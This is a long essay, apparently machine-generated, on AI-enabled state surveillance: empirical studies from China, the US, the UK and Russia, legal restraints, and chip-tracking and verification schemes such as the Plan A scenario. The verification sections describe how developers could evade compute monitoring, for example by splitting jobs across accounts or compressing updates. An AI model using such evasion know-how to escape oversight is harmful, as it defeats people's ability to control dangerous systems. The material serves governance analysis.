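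Brin is more persuasive about how hard it is to stop rulers from watching people, and Schneier is more persuasive about what happens when rulers watch. Both approve of citizens recording the police, but Crespo's case shows that citizens also need the power to punish the abuse they see. His recording helped him because a court accepted it as evidence and prosecutors acted on it. McCluskey's *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* adds that much corruption is already public. For example, everyone can see sugar producers reward politicians with campaign contributions for limiting imports, but the limits cost each voter too little to change many votes.

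Reciprocal transparency is also hard to combine with Bostrom's panopticon. To check on a freedom officer, citizens would have to see some of what the officer saw, including other people's private lives. Footage of someone building a weapon could also teach viewers how to build one. Bostrom warns that governments might be unable to explain such a threat in public for the same reason. The public would therefore have to rely on trusted oversight bodies or cryptographic records to confirm that officers behaved properly, a much weaker arrangement than Brin's second city.

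### Neighbours instead of officers

The investor Albert Wenger proposes a version with less state power in *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, written soon after a 2023 White House order on AI. He believes the ability to destroy will always grow faster than the ability to rebuild, and he expects that a government trying to suppress dangerous open-source AI would need ever more control over chips and algorithms. His alternative is a "post privacy world" in which most information is public by default, so that others could easily discover someone making a biological weapon in a basement. AI systems that shared human values would help detect the danger.

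Wenger argues that "observability does not require state power per se", and gives the example of the small community where he grew up, in which neighbours checked on anyone who had not left the house for a day. The example shows that people can look after one another without an official in charge. But small communities can also punish harmless differences, and someone they shun may have nowhere else to go. Wenger accepts that society would need massive changes to protect people from the consequences of disclosure. Even with those changes, neighbours who found a weapons laboratory would presumably call the police, who could also read all the public information. His plan might narrow the gap between what the state knows and what citizens know, but the state would still have more power to use force.

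His short-term proposals are much milder. He would make AI companies disclose what data they train on and how much training costs, and he prefers a voluntary pause on much larger open-source models to a government ban.

### Watching things and narrowing searches

In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from a worry similar to Bostrom's. He writes that one person's share of humanity's resources may eventually be enough to destroy the world, and that society would need to change significantly to cope. He argues that governments should keep track of dangerous things so that they have less need to keep track of everyone.

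Nuclear weapons show how well controlling a key material can work. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone with plutonium. Nielsen notes that there is no known easy way to make plutonium and that an international treaty controls its distribution. Inspectors can account for it without reading anyone's messages. Bostrom reports that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

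Bostrom recommends similar measures as a first step in biology. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. They could also track key equipment and run background checks on staff in certain laboratories. These measures involve watching only the people who work with the dangerous materials. Advanced AI chips are another candidate for such controls.

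The approach fails if the ingredients are widely available, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story. It also weakens as dangerous knowledge becomes more important than scarce materials, which Bostrom says is already happening in biology. Governments might then have to search information about people, and how they search would matter a great deal.

In a talk at an effective altruism conference, Ben Garfinkel (2018) compared two ways of finding a bomb in a bag. An officer who opens the bag sees everything inside. A perfectly accurate sniffer dog reveals only whether there is a bomb, and the bag's owner can hear whether it barked. Software could work like the dog, examining data and alerting a human only when it found something relevant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests going further and wiping AI monitors' memories after they finish their work.

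Garfinkel's most practical example involves a thief who robs several banks. The police could collect the records of every phone near three of them, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for a name on all three lists. Researchers showed in 2014 that cryptography can reveal only the matching names, perhaps one or two. Garfinkel believed that Estonia had already used a similar method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts.

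With such searches, the police would not see the records of most of the bystanders whose data they now obtain through geofence warrants. But the searches limit what officials learn, not what they may search for. Officials could use the same method that finds a robber who was near three banks to identify everyone who attended three protests.

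## What governments have done with AI surveillance so far

Police in Moscow have used Sfera, a face recognition system in the city's metro, to find people who attended protests. The system began as a quicker way for passengers to pay. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them before major public holidays, when no protest had begun.

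Evidence from one city cannot show how often governments use the surveillance capacity they have. More evidence comes from China, the United States and the United Kingdom, but much of it is contracts, patents and plans, which show what officials wanted but not always what they did.

### Protest and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition helped Chinese officials suppress unrest. They used a global database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of protest in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies signed with face recognition companies. In one of these contracts, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

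The researchers first looked at what police bought after unrest. When a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) had about 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in a quarter, its police signed about 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter. That is a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases for a rise of one standard deviation in unrest. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

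It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. The police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They combined 18 weather measures with information on whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day, and used them to predict local unrest. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI:

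unrest = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(W × A) + controls

Here A is the amount of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, and W is how favourable the conditions were to unrest. If β₃ is negative, AI weakens the effect of those conditions. The main estimates, in standard deviations, were:

| What local government had bought | Effect of favourable conditions on unrest (β₂) | Change if purchases were one standard deviation higher (β₃) |
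|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for the police | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| Face recognition and cameras for the police | 0.91 | −0.57 |
| AI for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | −0.04 |

Buying extra face recognition cut the effect of favourable conditions by about a quarter, and buying it together with cameras cut the effect by more than half. AI for hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not just reflect competent or modern local governments. Cameras without AI did not suppress unrest either, which fits the argument that footage is of limited use until someone or something can analyse it.

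The evidence has weaknesses. The estimate for face recognition alone is only marginally significant in the simplest version of the test, though it becomes firmer when the researchers allow for differences in population. Weather predicted little about unrest unless combined with information about protests elsewhere. Contracts don't show how the police used what they bought, and officials who bought AI may also have become more repressive in other ways. However, Beraja and colleagues found much the same effect after allowing for police hiring, and no sign that officials' promotion prospects explained it. Face recognition probably did reduce unrest, but the study cannot show whether it helped the police catch organisers or frightened people into staying at home.

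Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the claim that AI reduces the labour needed for surveillance. Repression also helped the AI industry. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Even so, Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

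### Language models in Chinese censorship and policing

Those contracts predate the spread of large language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute funded by the Human Rights Foundation, found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which need them to comply with the law. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for censors, the researchers concluded that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements.

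China also shows how a government can use safety rules for political control. Under a national standard, developers must reject any source of training data that is more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information" and test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Other regulations forbid output that incites "subversion of state power" or harms the country's image, and officials can block the public release of a model that fails a security assessment. Dwarkesh Patel's fear that governments would use AI safety law against dissent therefore fairly describes existing Chinese policy. The three US state laws on frontier AI have no comparable provisions.

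The police are also modernising their cameras. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that local authorities were adding computer vision and language models to millions of old cameras. The older network was built to identify particular people and sent its footage to central data centres, while the new systems are supposed to analyse behaviour and predict unrest. OODA Loop's *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* says the investigation drew on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts. The documents and interviews are good evidence that governments are buying the systems, but not that the predictions are accurate.

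Patents show in more detail what Chinese institutions would like to build. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a method from the Fujian Police Academy that combines cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn of a gathering crowd. A university in Chongqing designed a system to watch petitioners, people who ask the authorities to right a wrong. It would look for strong emotion in their faces and voices when they met officials. It would also rate them as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had been without steady work for over a year, or had stayed at home for a week. These criteria would catch many people who were merely poor, ill or angry. China Media Project says it is unclear whether officials will fully deploy all these systems.

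At least one system had progressed beyond a patent. DW reported that a researcher had found an unprotected demonstration version of a tracking system designed for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. The demonstration contained real data. This was dangerous regardless of the state's intentions, because anyone who found the system could have looked up the people in it.

Chinese surveillance still has large gaps. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the RAND research institute, Mei (2026) describes AI as a way to work around a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has never unified, but warns that the technology may create new vulnerabilities. Monitoring minority languages is also difficult. Ryan and colleagues found that the state was paying for models that could monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial ones did it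 badly. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) describes tests in which Chinese models still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, months after a sweeping new law on ethnic unity took effect. The police may have better models than the public does, but the tests suggest that the law requires more than widely available AI can do.

Monitoring also reaches people outside China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers surveillance operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises one that Anthropic linked to the Chinese government. Its operators used Anthropic's Claude models to write dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. They collected birth dates, immigration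 dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

The case shows that a language model can do the work of a junior intelligence analyst. Anthropic, which reported the case, supports chip restrictions on China and benefits from appearing vigilant, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it blamed the right people. Anthropic also says that it chose notable cases, not typical ones. OpenAI has also provided evidence, having earlier reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

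Hong Kong may soon be a test of purpose drift. In September 2026 its chief executive, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" that would analyse data from across the government in real time to improve city management and emergency response. A senior official said it was not meant to monitor individuals. Human Rights in China points out that the plan includes a police-led platform, and wants clear limits on who can access the data and how long it is kept.

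### Number plates and faces in the United States

The private company Flock Safety runs one of the largest surveillance networks in the United States. Its cameras photograph passing vehicles and record the time and place. Software reads the number plates and recognises features such as make and colour, so an officer can look for a car without knowing its plate. Sania and colleagues report that the cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities. Flock said in 2025 that its network was making over 20 billion plate readings a month. The cameras record anyone who drives past, whether or not the police suspect them of anything.

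Police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations control the data from their own cameras and can share it with others, so a local officer can search cameras across the country. Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state limits on license plate data. Officers must enter a reason for each search, but many reasons are too vague for anyone to check, and Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. The system also draws on an FBI database of wanted vehicles and people. Such databases are often out of date, which can lead officers to stop the wrong driver.

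Bondank warns in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (2026) that Flock has built a system that can track dissenters. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation examined 12 million Flock searches and found hundreds connected with protests. Some of these may have concerned real crimes, so the total is not a count of improper searches.

Other abuses are clearer. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock 228 times to track the vehicles of his former girlfriend and her new partner. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records later showed deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the abortion. Later that year, Illinois officials found that Flock had broken state law by giving federal border officers access to the state's data.

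Immigration officers have also used face recognition in the street. The news site 404 Media revealed in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the image with about 200 million government photographs. According to an internal document, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep their pictures for 15 years even if they were citizens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit in January 2026 that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. In one case the app gave two different names for the same woman. Such an error does not prove deliberate misuse, but someone could lose their liberty if an officer trusted the app more than the person's documents.

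Speech can bring immigrants under scrutiny too. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, cites reports that the US government used AI in early 2025 to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, in a programme officials called "Catch and Revoke". Officials could cancel a visa without the evidence needed for a criminal conviction, so mistakes by the software would be harder to challenge.

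### Police vans and intelligence agencies in the United Kingdom

British police use live face recognition more openly. Cameras on a van scan the faces of everyone who walks past, and software compares them with a watchlist. Sania and colleagues counted 13 forces using such vans in 2025. Britain has no law dedicated to face recognition, so officers follow piecemeal guidance and have wide discretion to decide when a deployment is proportionate.

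London's Metropolitan Police reported that its facial recognition cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. The scans produced more than 2,000 alerts, which led to 962 arrests, or roughly one for every 3,300 faces. Only ten alerts were false. Eight of those involved Black people, but ten false alerts are too few to measure bias reliably. The technology had improved a great deal since earlier London trials, in which University of Essex researchers could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, according to their 2019 report.

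Greater accuracy addresses the objection that the system makes mistakes, but it strengthens the objection that police could use it to find people on an unjust watchlist. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of vans from 10 to 50.

Much less is known about the intelligence agencies. Privacy International concludes from leaks, procurement notices and public statements that they appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that their tools can probably map relationships, analyse sentiment and predict people's movements. Its findings do not show how many people the agencies watch or whether the agencies have broken the law.

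Privacy International's criticism of the rules is better supported. It found that British governments have been slow to regulate AI and have exempted intelligence agencies from many of the existing rules. In July 2025 the government also promised an extra £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI.

Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws* reported that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had also asked for looser safeguards on bulk personal datasets, partly so that they could train AI. These datasets can include many people of no interest to the agencies. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy.

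### Effects on speech and crime

Fear of surveillance can change what people read. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "al-Qaeda". He compared the months before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data the US National Security Agency was collecting. Views fell by nearly 30%. Interest may have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing that April, so part of the fall could have been a return to normal. But traffic had not recovered when his data ended, more than a year after the revelations.

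*Under Surveillance* (2016), an experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, avoided that problem by assigning people to groups at random. She first reminded some of the 255 participants that the government might monitor what they did online. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought most Americans disagreed with them, especially those who believed surveillance was justified. The experiment measured only what people said they would do.

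Neither study involved AI, and both took place in the United States, where few readers or commenters risked arrest. The studies make it plausible that AI surveillance silences people, but they cannot show by how much. People may also get used to being watched. James Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents, observes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that cameras are everywhere in London and life has changed little. He thinks this is partly because nobody watches most of the footage. If software starts analyzing it, London's experience so far will be a poor guide to how people will react.

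The benefits to policing are also hard to measure. The London arrests do not show how many suspects officers would have found anyway, or what they could have done with the same time and money. Flock has claimed that its technology helps solve a tenth of reported crime in the United States, but the figure comes from the company's own research. The best evidence is about ordinary cameras. A review of 40 years of studies by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with CCTV compared with similar areas without, but found no clear effect on violent crime. Schemes worked better when staff actively watched the screens, so AI monitoring might help further, though the review did not test this.

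Collecting more data does not necessarily make people safer. Ball recalls that the NSA struggled to find successes to justify its mass collection, and could point only to a case involving an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. AI might produce better results by analysing data that nobody had time to read, but police who want to search a whole population should have to show that it does, because the search itself affects innocent people.

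### Restraints that have worked

Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck, an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, and tested it publicly before relying on it. Developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens or who had non-Western nationalities, and the city abandoned it after a series of bias audits. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, SlimmeCheck was the only one that officials had formally dismantled.

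Some American cities have given up their number plate cameras. In 2025 Austin, Texas, let its contract with the camera supplier Flock lapse, and Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its own after the state found that federal officers had gained access to the data. Local councils can act quickly because they control the contracts. But even 100 cancellations would affect fewer than 2% of the 6,000 places with Flock cameras, and a driver who leaves Evanston may pass another town's cameras within minutes.

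A ban on a particular tool can have the same weakness if it covers only an agency's own software, because the agency can still use someone else's. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin, which had its own restrictions, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

Courts have more often changed how police use AI than stopped them from using it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. The force rewrote its policies and resumed using the technology, but officers now had to work within published limits, which was a real gain for liberty. In the United States, *Chatrie* strengthened protection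 for phone location data but left number plate readers for later cases.

The EU has gone further through legislation. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned the police from identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric features in real time, with three exceptions:

1. searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
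3. finding suspects in certain serious crimes.

A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. A court or independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance. The Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or CCTV.

The ban has important gaps. It covers only live identification, so the police may still search recorded footage under less strict rules. They could wait until a demonstration ended and then search the recordings for suspects. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, as British rules often do for intelligence agencies. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data has a similar exemption for police and security services, according to Sania and colleagues. Such exemptions may protect legitimate secrets, but they also remove the limits on some of the most powerful agencies.

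### What caused the growth

Officials in all three countries had reasons to watch people before they had powerful AI. Chinese police bought face recognition in response to unrest. American immigration officers turned to new tools during a political drive to deport more people, and data brokers were already selling location records. British agencies already held bulk datasets when they asked for looser rules on using them to train AI.

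Even some of the harshest surveillance has needed little sophistication. In Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines medical, location, electricity and communications records with pictures from cameras, some of which use software designed to recognise Uyghur faces. Investigators found that the authorities used simple rules rather than machine learning to decide whom to detain. AI helped collect the information, but the government had already decided to treat an ethnic group as suspects.

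Even so, AI has made a significant difference. In the Chinese contracts, cameras suppressed unrest only in combination with face recognition, which suggests that AI made existing equipment much more useful to the police. That success also gave officials a reason to buy more cameras and face recognition. Politics and the sale of data started most of the growth described here, and AI sped it up by making the data worth collecting. Ball's claim that pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets is too strong for China, where censors still need human reviewers and widely available models struggle with minority languages. Both limits are likely to weaken.

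The type of government matters too, although Sania and colleagues found similar design features in democracies and autocracies:

| System | Announced purpose | Documented harm or weakness | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Detect welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged foreigners more often in tests | Abandoned after audits |
| Face recognition vans, UK | Find suspects | Wide police discretion | Expanding |
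| Flock, United States | Solve crime | Vague reasons for searches; weak control over sharing | Expanding |
| Sfera, Russia | Speed up metro payments | Detention of protesters | Expanding |
| Joint Operations Platform, China | Public security | Mass detention of Uyghurs | Expanding |

The sixth system, Israel's Lavender, recommended military targets in Gaza. Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type does not fully explain whether a system has features that enable repression. However, they looked for dangerous features and left restraints for later work. Their comparison therefore shows that democracies can build dangerous tools, but it does not show that the tools do equal harm everywhere.

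Countries differ much more in what happens after someone complains. A Welsh campaigner took the police to court over face recognition and won, and they changed their rules. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow police had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using face recognition to identify and arrest him. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the body behind the court, and the ruling did not stop the surveillance.

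Citizens of autocracies have had to rely mostly on practical limits on surveillance, such as too few analysts and agencies that do not share their records. AI weakens both limits. People in democracies benefit from them too, but can also use courts, elections and the press, provided they find out what the government is doing. Finding out is hardest where intelligence agencies work in secret and where a search leaves no trace that its subject will see.

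## Whether watching chips can replace watching people

Unlike cameras, number-plate readers and bulk datasets, a register of AI chips collects information about machines rather than people, so it might guard against dangerous AI without anyone reading a private message. Such a register follows Paul Christiano's advice to keep track of dangerous things. It suits the training of very large models, which takes thousands of expensive chips working together for weeks, much better than it suits the everyday use of AI. To learn what someone is doing with a finished model, an inspector has to look at the data passing through the chips, and that data is often a conversation.

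### Why hardware is easier to track than software

Unlike a model's files, chips are physical objects that nobody can quickly copy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies have much compute and that inspectors can measure it, for example by operations per second, memory or the number of devices working together.

The high price of AI chips also makes them easier to monitor. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports such controls, says an H100 costs $40,000. At that price, the 100,000 chips that could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month would cost $4 billion. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would draw 140 megawatts in total. An electricity supplier would notice such a customer, and satellites could photograph the cooling equipment.

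Few companies can make the chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. A government that can inspect those factories can count new chips as they leave.

### What the simpler checks reveal about users

A chip register needs a serial number, an owner and an address for each chip. When the owner is a large company or a university, the entry contains nothing about the people who use its computers. The register would record personal information only if it covered hardware that people keep at home.

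A location check can show whether a chip is still roughly where its owner says it is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in km = 200 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is less than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's key and responding from another machine. The check doesn't show what the chip is doing. If a chip stops responding, officials learn that it is missing but not who has it.

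Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the racks, check the seals and compare the electricity bill with the equipment. In doing so, they observe the engineers and guards, but not the users.

Cloud providers' records reveal more, because they show who rented chips, how many and for how long. The effect on privacy depends largely on how large a rental must be before providers have to report it. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for a month costs about $1.4 million and provides roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the three state laws on frontier AI. A rule that covered only rentals at least that large would hardly affect private individuals. But a developer could split a large job among many small accounts, and regulators could catch that only by combining records from several providers or lowering the reporting limit. Either change would subject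 customers who have nothing to do with dangerous AI to monitoring.

### Confirming what a chip is computing

None of these checks would catch a company that trained a forbidden model on registered chips in an inspected building. Inspectors need evidence about the computation itself to detect this.

One approach is to limit how much data racks of chips can exchange. When many racks train a model together, they have to keep sending one another corrections to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, a full set of corrections is a terabyte. Chips that answer users' questions send mostly text, which takes up far less data. If the wiring let each rack send only 10 megabytes a second, a full set of corrections would take almost 28 hours, while conversations would pass freely and nobody would have to read any of the data. However, developers can compress the corrections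 and send them less often, and it isn't clear how much the limit would slow a developer who did this across thousands of racks.

A second approach is to record the work and repeat some of it. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves the racks. Inspectors pick some of the recorded jobs at random, and a separate computer runs them again to see whether the declared model gives the same answers. If inspectors repeat a fraction f of all jobs, and the developer has hidden k forbidden ones among them, the chance of catching at least one is

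1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If inspectors re-ran one job in 1,000, a developer who hid 3,000 forbidden jobs would have a 95% chance of getting caught. The inspectors would also have to limit the size of each job, or the developer could pack the training into a few very large ones.

The equipment is fairly cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and that tapping the links inside it would cost 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion site, that is less than $1 million for the outside links and $20 million to $150 million for the inside ones.

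Privacy is a harder problem, because a tap that copies readable traffic also copies people's questions. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes giving the inspector only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the data. The data centre keeps the originals. If the inspector later demands a random sample, the data centre enters it into a secure computer that releases only a report in an agreed format. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper with a similar design, adds that confidential data should never leave the building, even encrypted, and that engineers could fit the system to existing chips.

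These designs protect users from the inspector, but not from the company or their own government. The data centre has to store readable evidence for as long as an inspector might ask for it, which rules out zero data retention. A court order or a secret demand could then force the company to hand over the stored conversations. Deleting them sooner would protect users better, but inspectors would have less time to challenge a suspicious job.

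*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to check compliance with international agreements on AI, and argues that research now could reduce the costs and security concerns involved. It predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields, such as weapons. The United Nations considers simpler facts verifiable by states today or in the near future, including the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference.

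*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, which could give people access to AI that a cruder agreement would take away.

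| Check | What inspectors learn | What it reveals about users | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip, and where | Nothing, if it covers only data centres | Needs a law more than research |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing | Now or soon |
| Site inspection | Number of chips, wiring, electricity use | Nothing, unless inspectors copy data | Now |
| Cloud records | Who rents chips, how many, how long | Names and spending of large customers | Providers already keep billing records |
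| Limits on traffic between racks | Whether the site can easily train large models | Nothing | Research |
| Taps that share hashes | Whether sampled jobs match what the company declared | Little to the inspector, but the company stores everything | Research |
| Taps that share readable traffic | The same, plus the content | Potentially every conversation | Copying is easy; checking is research |

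The last row shows a danger to liberty. A government could install taps to verify an agreement and be able to use them for surveillance before they worked for verification.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, combines most of these checks in its Plan A. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030.

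Neither country trusts the other, so the plan tries to make large-scale cheating visible. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario's authors estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. In his essay on chip regulation, Alexander lists the main rules:

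1. Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
2. Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell.
3. Data centres register, accept inspections and protect themselves against hackers.
4. The chips eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them. Cruder off-switches would serve until that software was ready.
5. Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and can prove which code they are running.

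The monitoring would later spread beyond computing. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a passage in which the participating countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones with similar monitoring and limit the number of robots. These restrictions are meant to prevent uncontrolled growth, which could start another arms race, but they also show how a system for watching chips could be extended to factories.

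Alexander wrote some of Plan A and wants it to succeed, which matters when weighing his estimates of its costs. He left his name off it partly so that he could discuss it more freely. He also co-wrote the authors' previous scenario, *AI 2027*, and has recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology.

### The comparison with controlled drugs

Alexander argues that governments already regulate ordinary products this closely. In the United States, factories and pharmacies that handle potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax must register, keep their stock secure and accept inspections. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people outside the industry hardly notice the rules. Alexander thinks chip factories would be even easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and larger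 companies own them.

The comparison is persuasive for factories and data centres, but less so for users. As Alexander notes, pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The AI equivalent would be a record of who asked a model for what. A chip register would not contain such records, but a system for monitoring inference might.

Alexander concedes three drawbacks. First, regulation of the chip industry would become much stricter. He roughly summarizes the change as a move from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile, though he, a chip expert and an AI model all gave different estimates. He expects chips to cost perhaps a few percent more, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year.

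Second, governments might have to tax phones and computers for a while if production grew very quickly. Third, companies could not train new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander says this would be a real loss of freedom, although he doubts that companies will still give models away if training one costs $10 billion. Officials would not search home computers for existing models.

To make up for the loss of open weights, Plan A would require companies to publish their research so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Alexander, who supports the plan, is less confident. Like those who make the near-twin argument, he worries that a less idealistic government might ban open weights and then drop the publication requirement.

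He also argues that much of the control already exists. By his account, the Trump administration introduced several rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to:

- identify their customers as strictly as banks do, and prove that those customers identify their own customers;
- certify that customers have promised to inform the US government before disclosing the weights of any model trained on the chips;
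- certify the physical security of their customers' customers;
- send the chips to an outside laboratory that checks their performance.

As far as Alexander knows, nobody who calls Plan A a threat to freedom commented on these rules.

The precedent is narrower than it sounds, because Alexander himself describes the rules as part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China. Plan A might subject an American university to inspection for buying chips at home, which export conditions do not do. The rules do show that a government can demand a lot of information about chips without asking what anyone typed. They also show how such demands spread, because once a chipmaker must answer for its customers' customers, a small firm may have to identify itself over a sale it took no part in. People's silence about an obscure export rule is weak evidence that they would accept a permanent rule at home.

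### Who could read the conversations

Alexander mostly defends the rules for factories, owners and training runs, whereas the *AI 2040* critic is worried about inference. Under Plan A, nearly all inference would take place in data centres where governments could tap the traffic in plain text. Alexander could therefore be right about the chip register even if the critic is right about the taps.

The scenario promises zero data retention for some consumers, but the critic says that it sets these worldwide limits:

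| Treatment of users' data | Maximum compute, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No promise of zero retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that the system would keep a random sample of conversations. Guaranteed privacy would cover only about a millionth of the permitted compute.

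That ratio makes the plan look slightly worse than it is, because it compares caps, and the world could take years to reach the highest one. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032. The private allowance would be 1/50,000 of that.

The share of compute that can run privately also differs from the share of conversations that can be private. Suppose each chip ran a small model that produced 2,000 tokens a second. Then 100,000 chips would produce about 17 trillion tokens a day, or nearly 1,600 words for every person on Earth. That might be enough for most casual chat. But only fairly weak models could run privately, and people would want a strong model for the uses that worry the critic most, such as planning an election campaign or a lawsuit. Those uses would not be protected.

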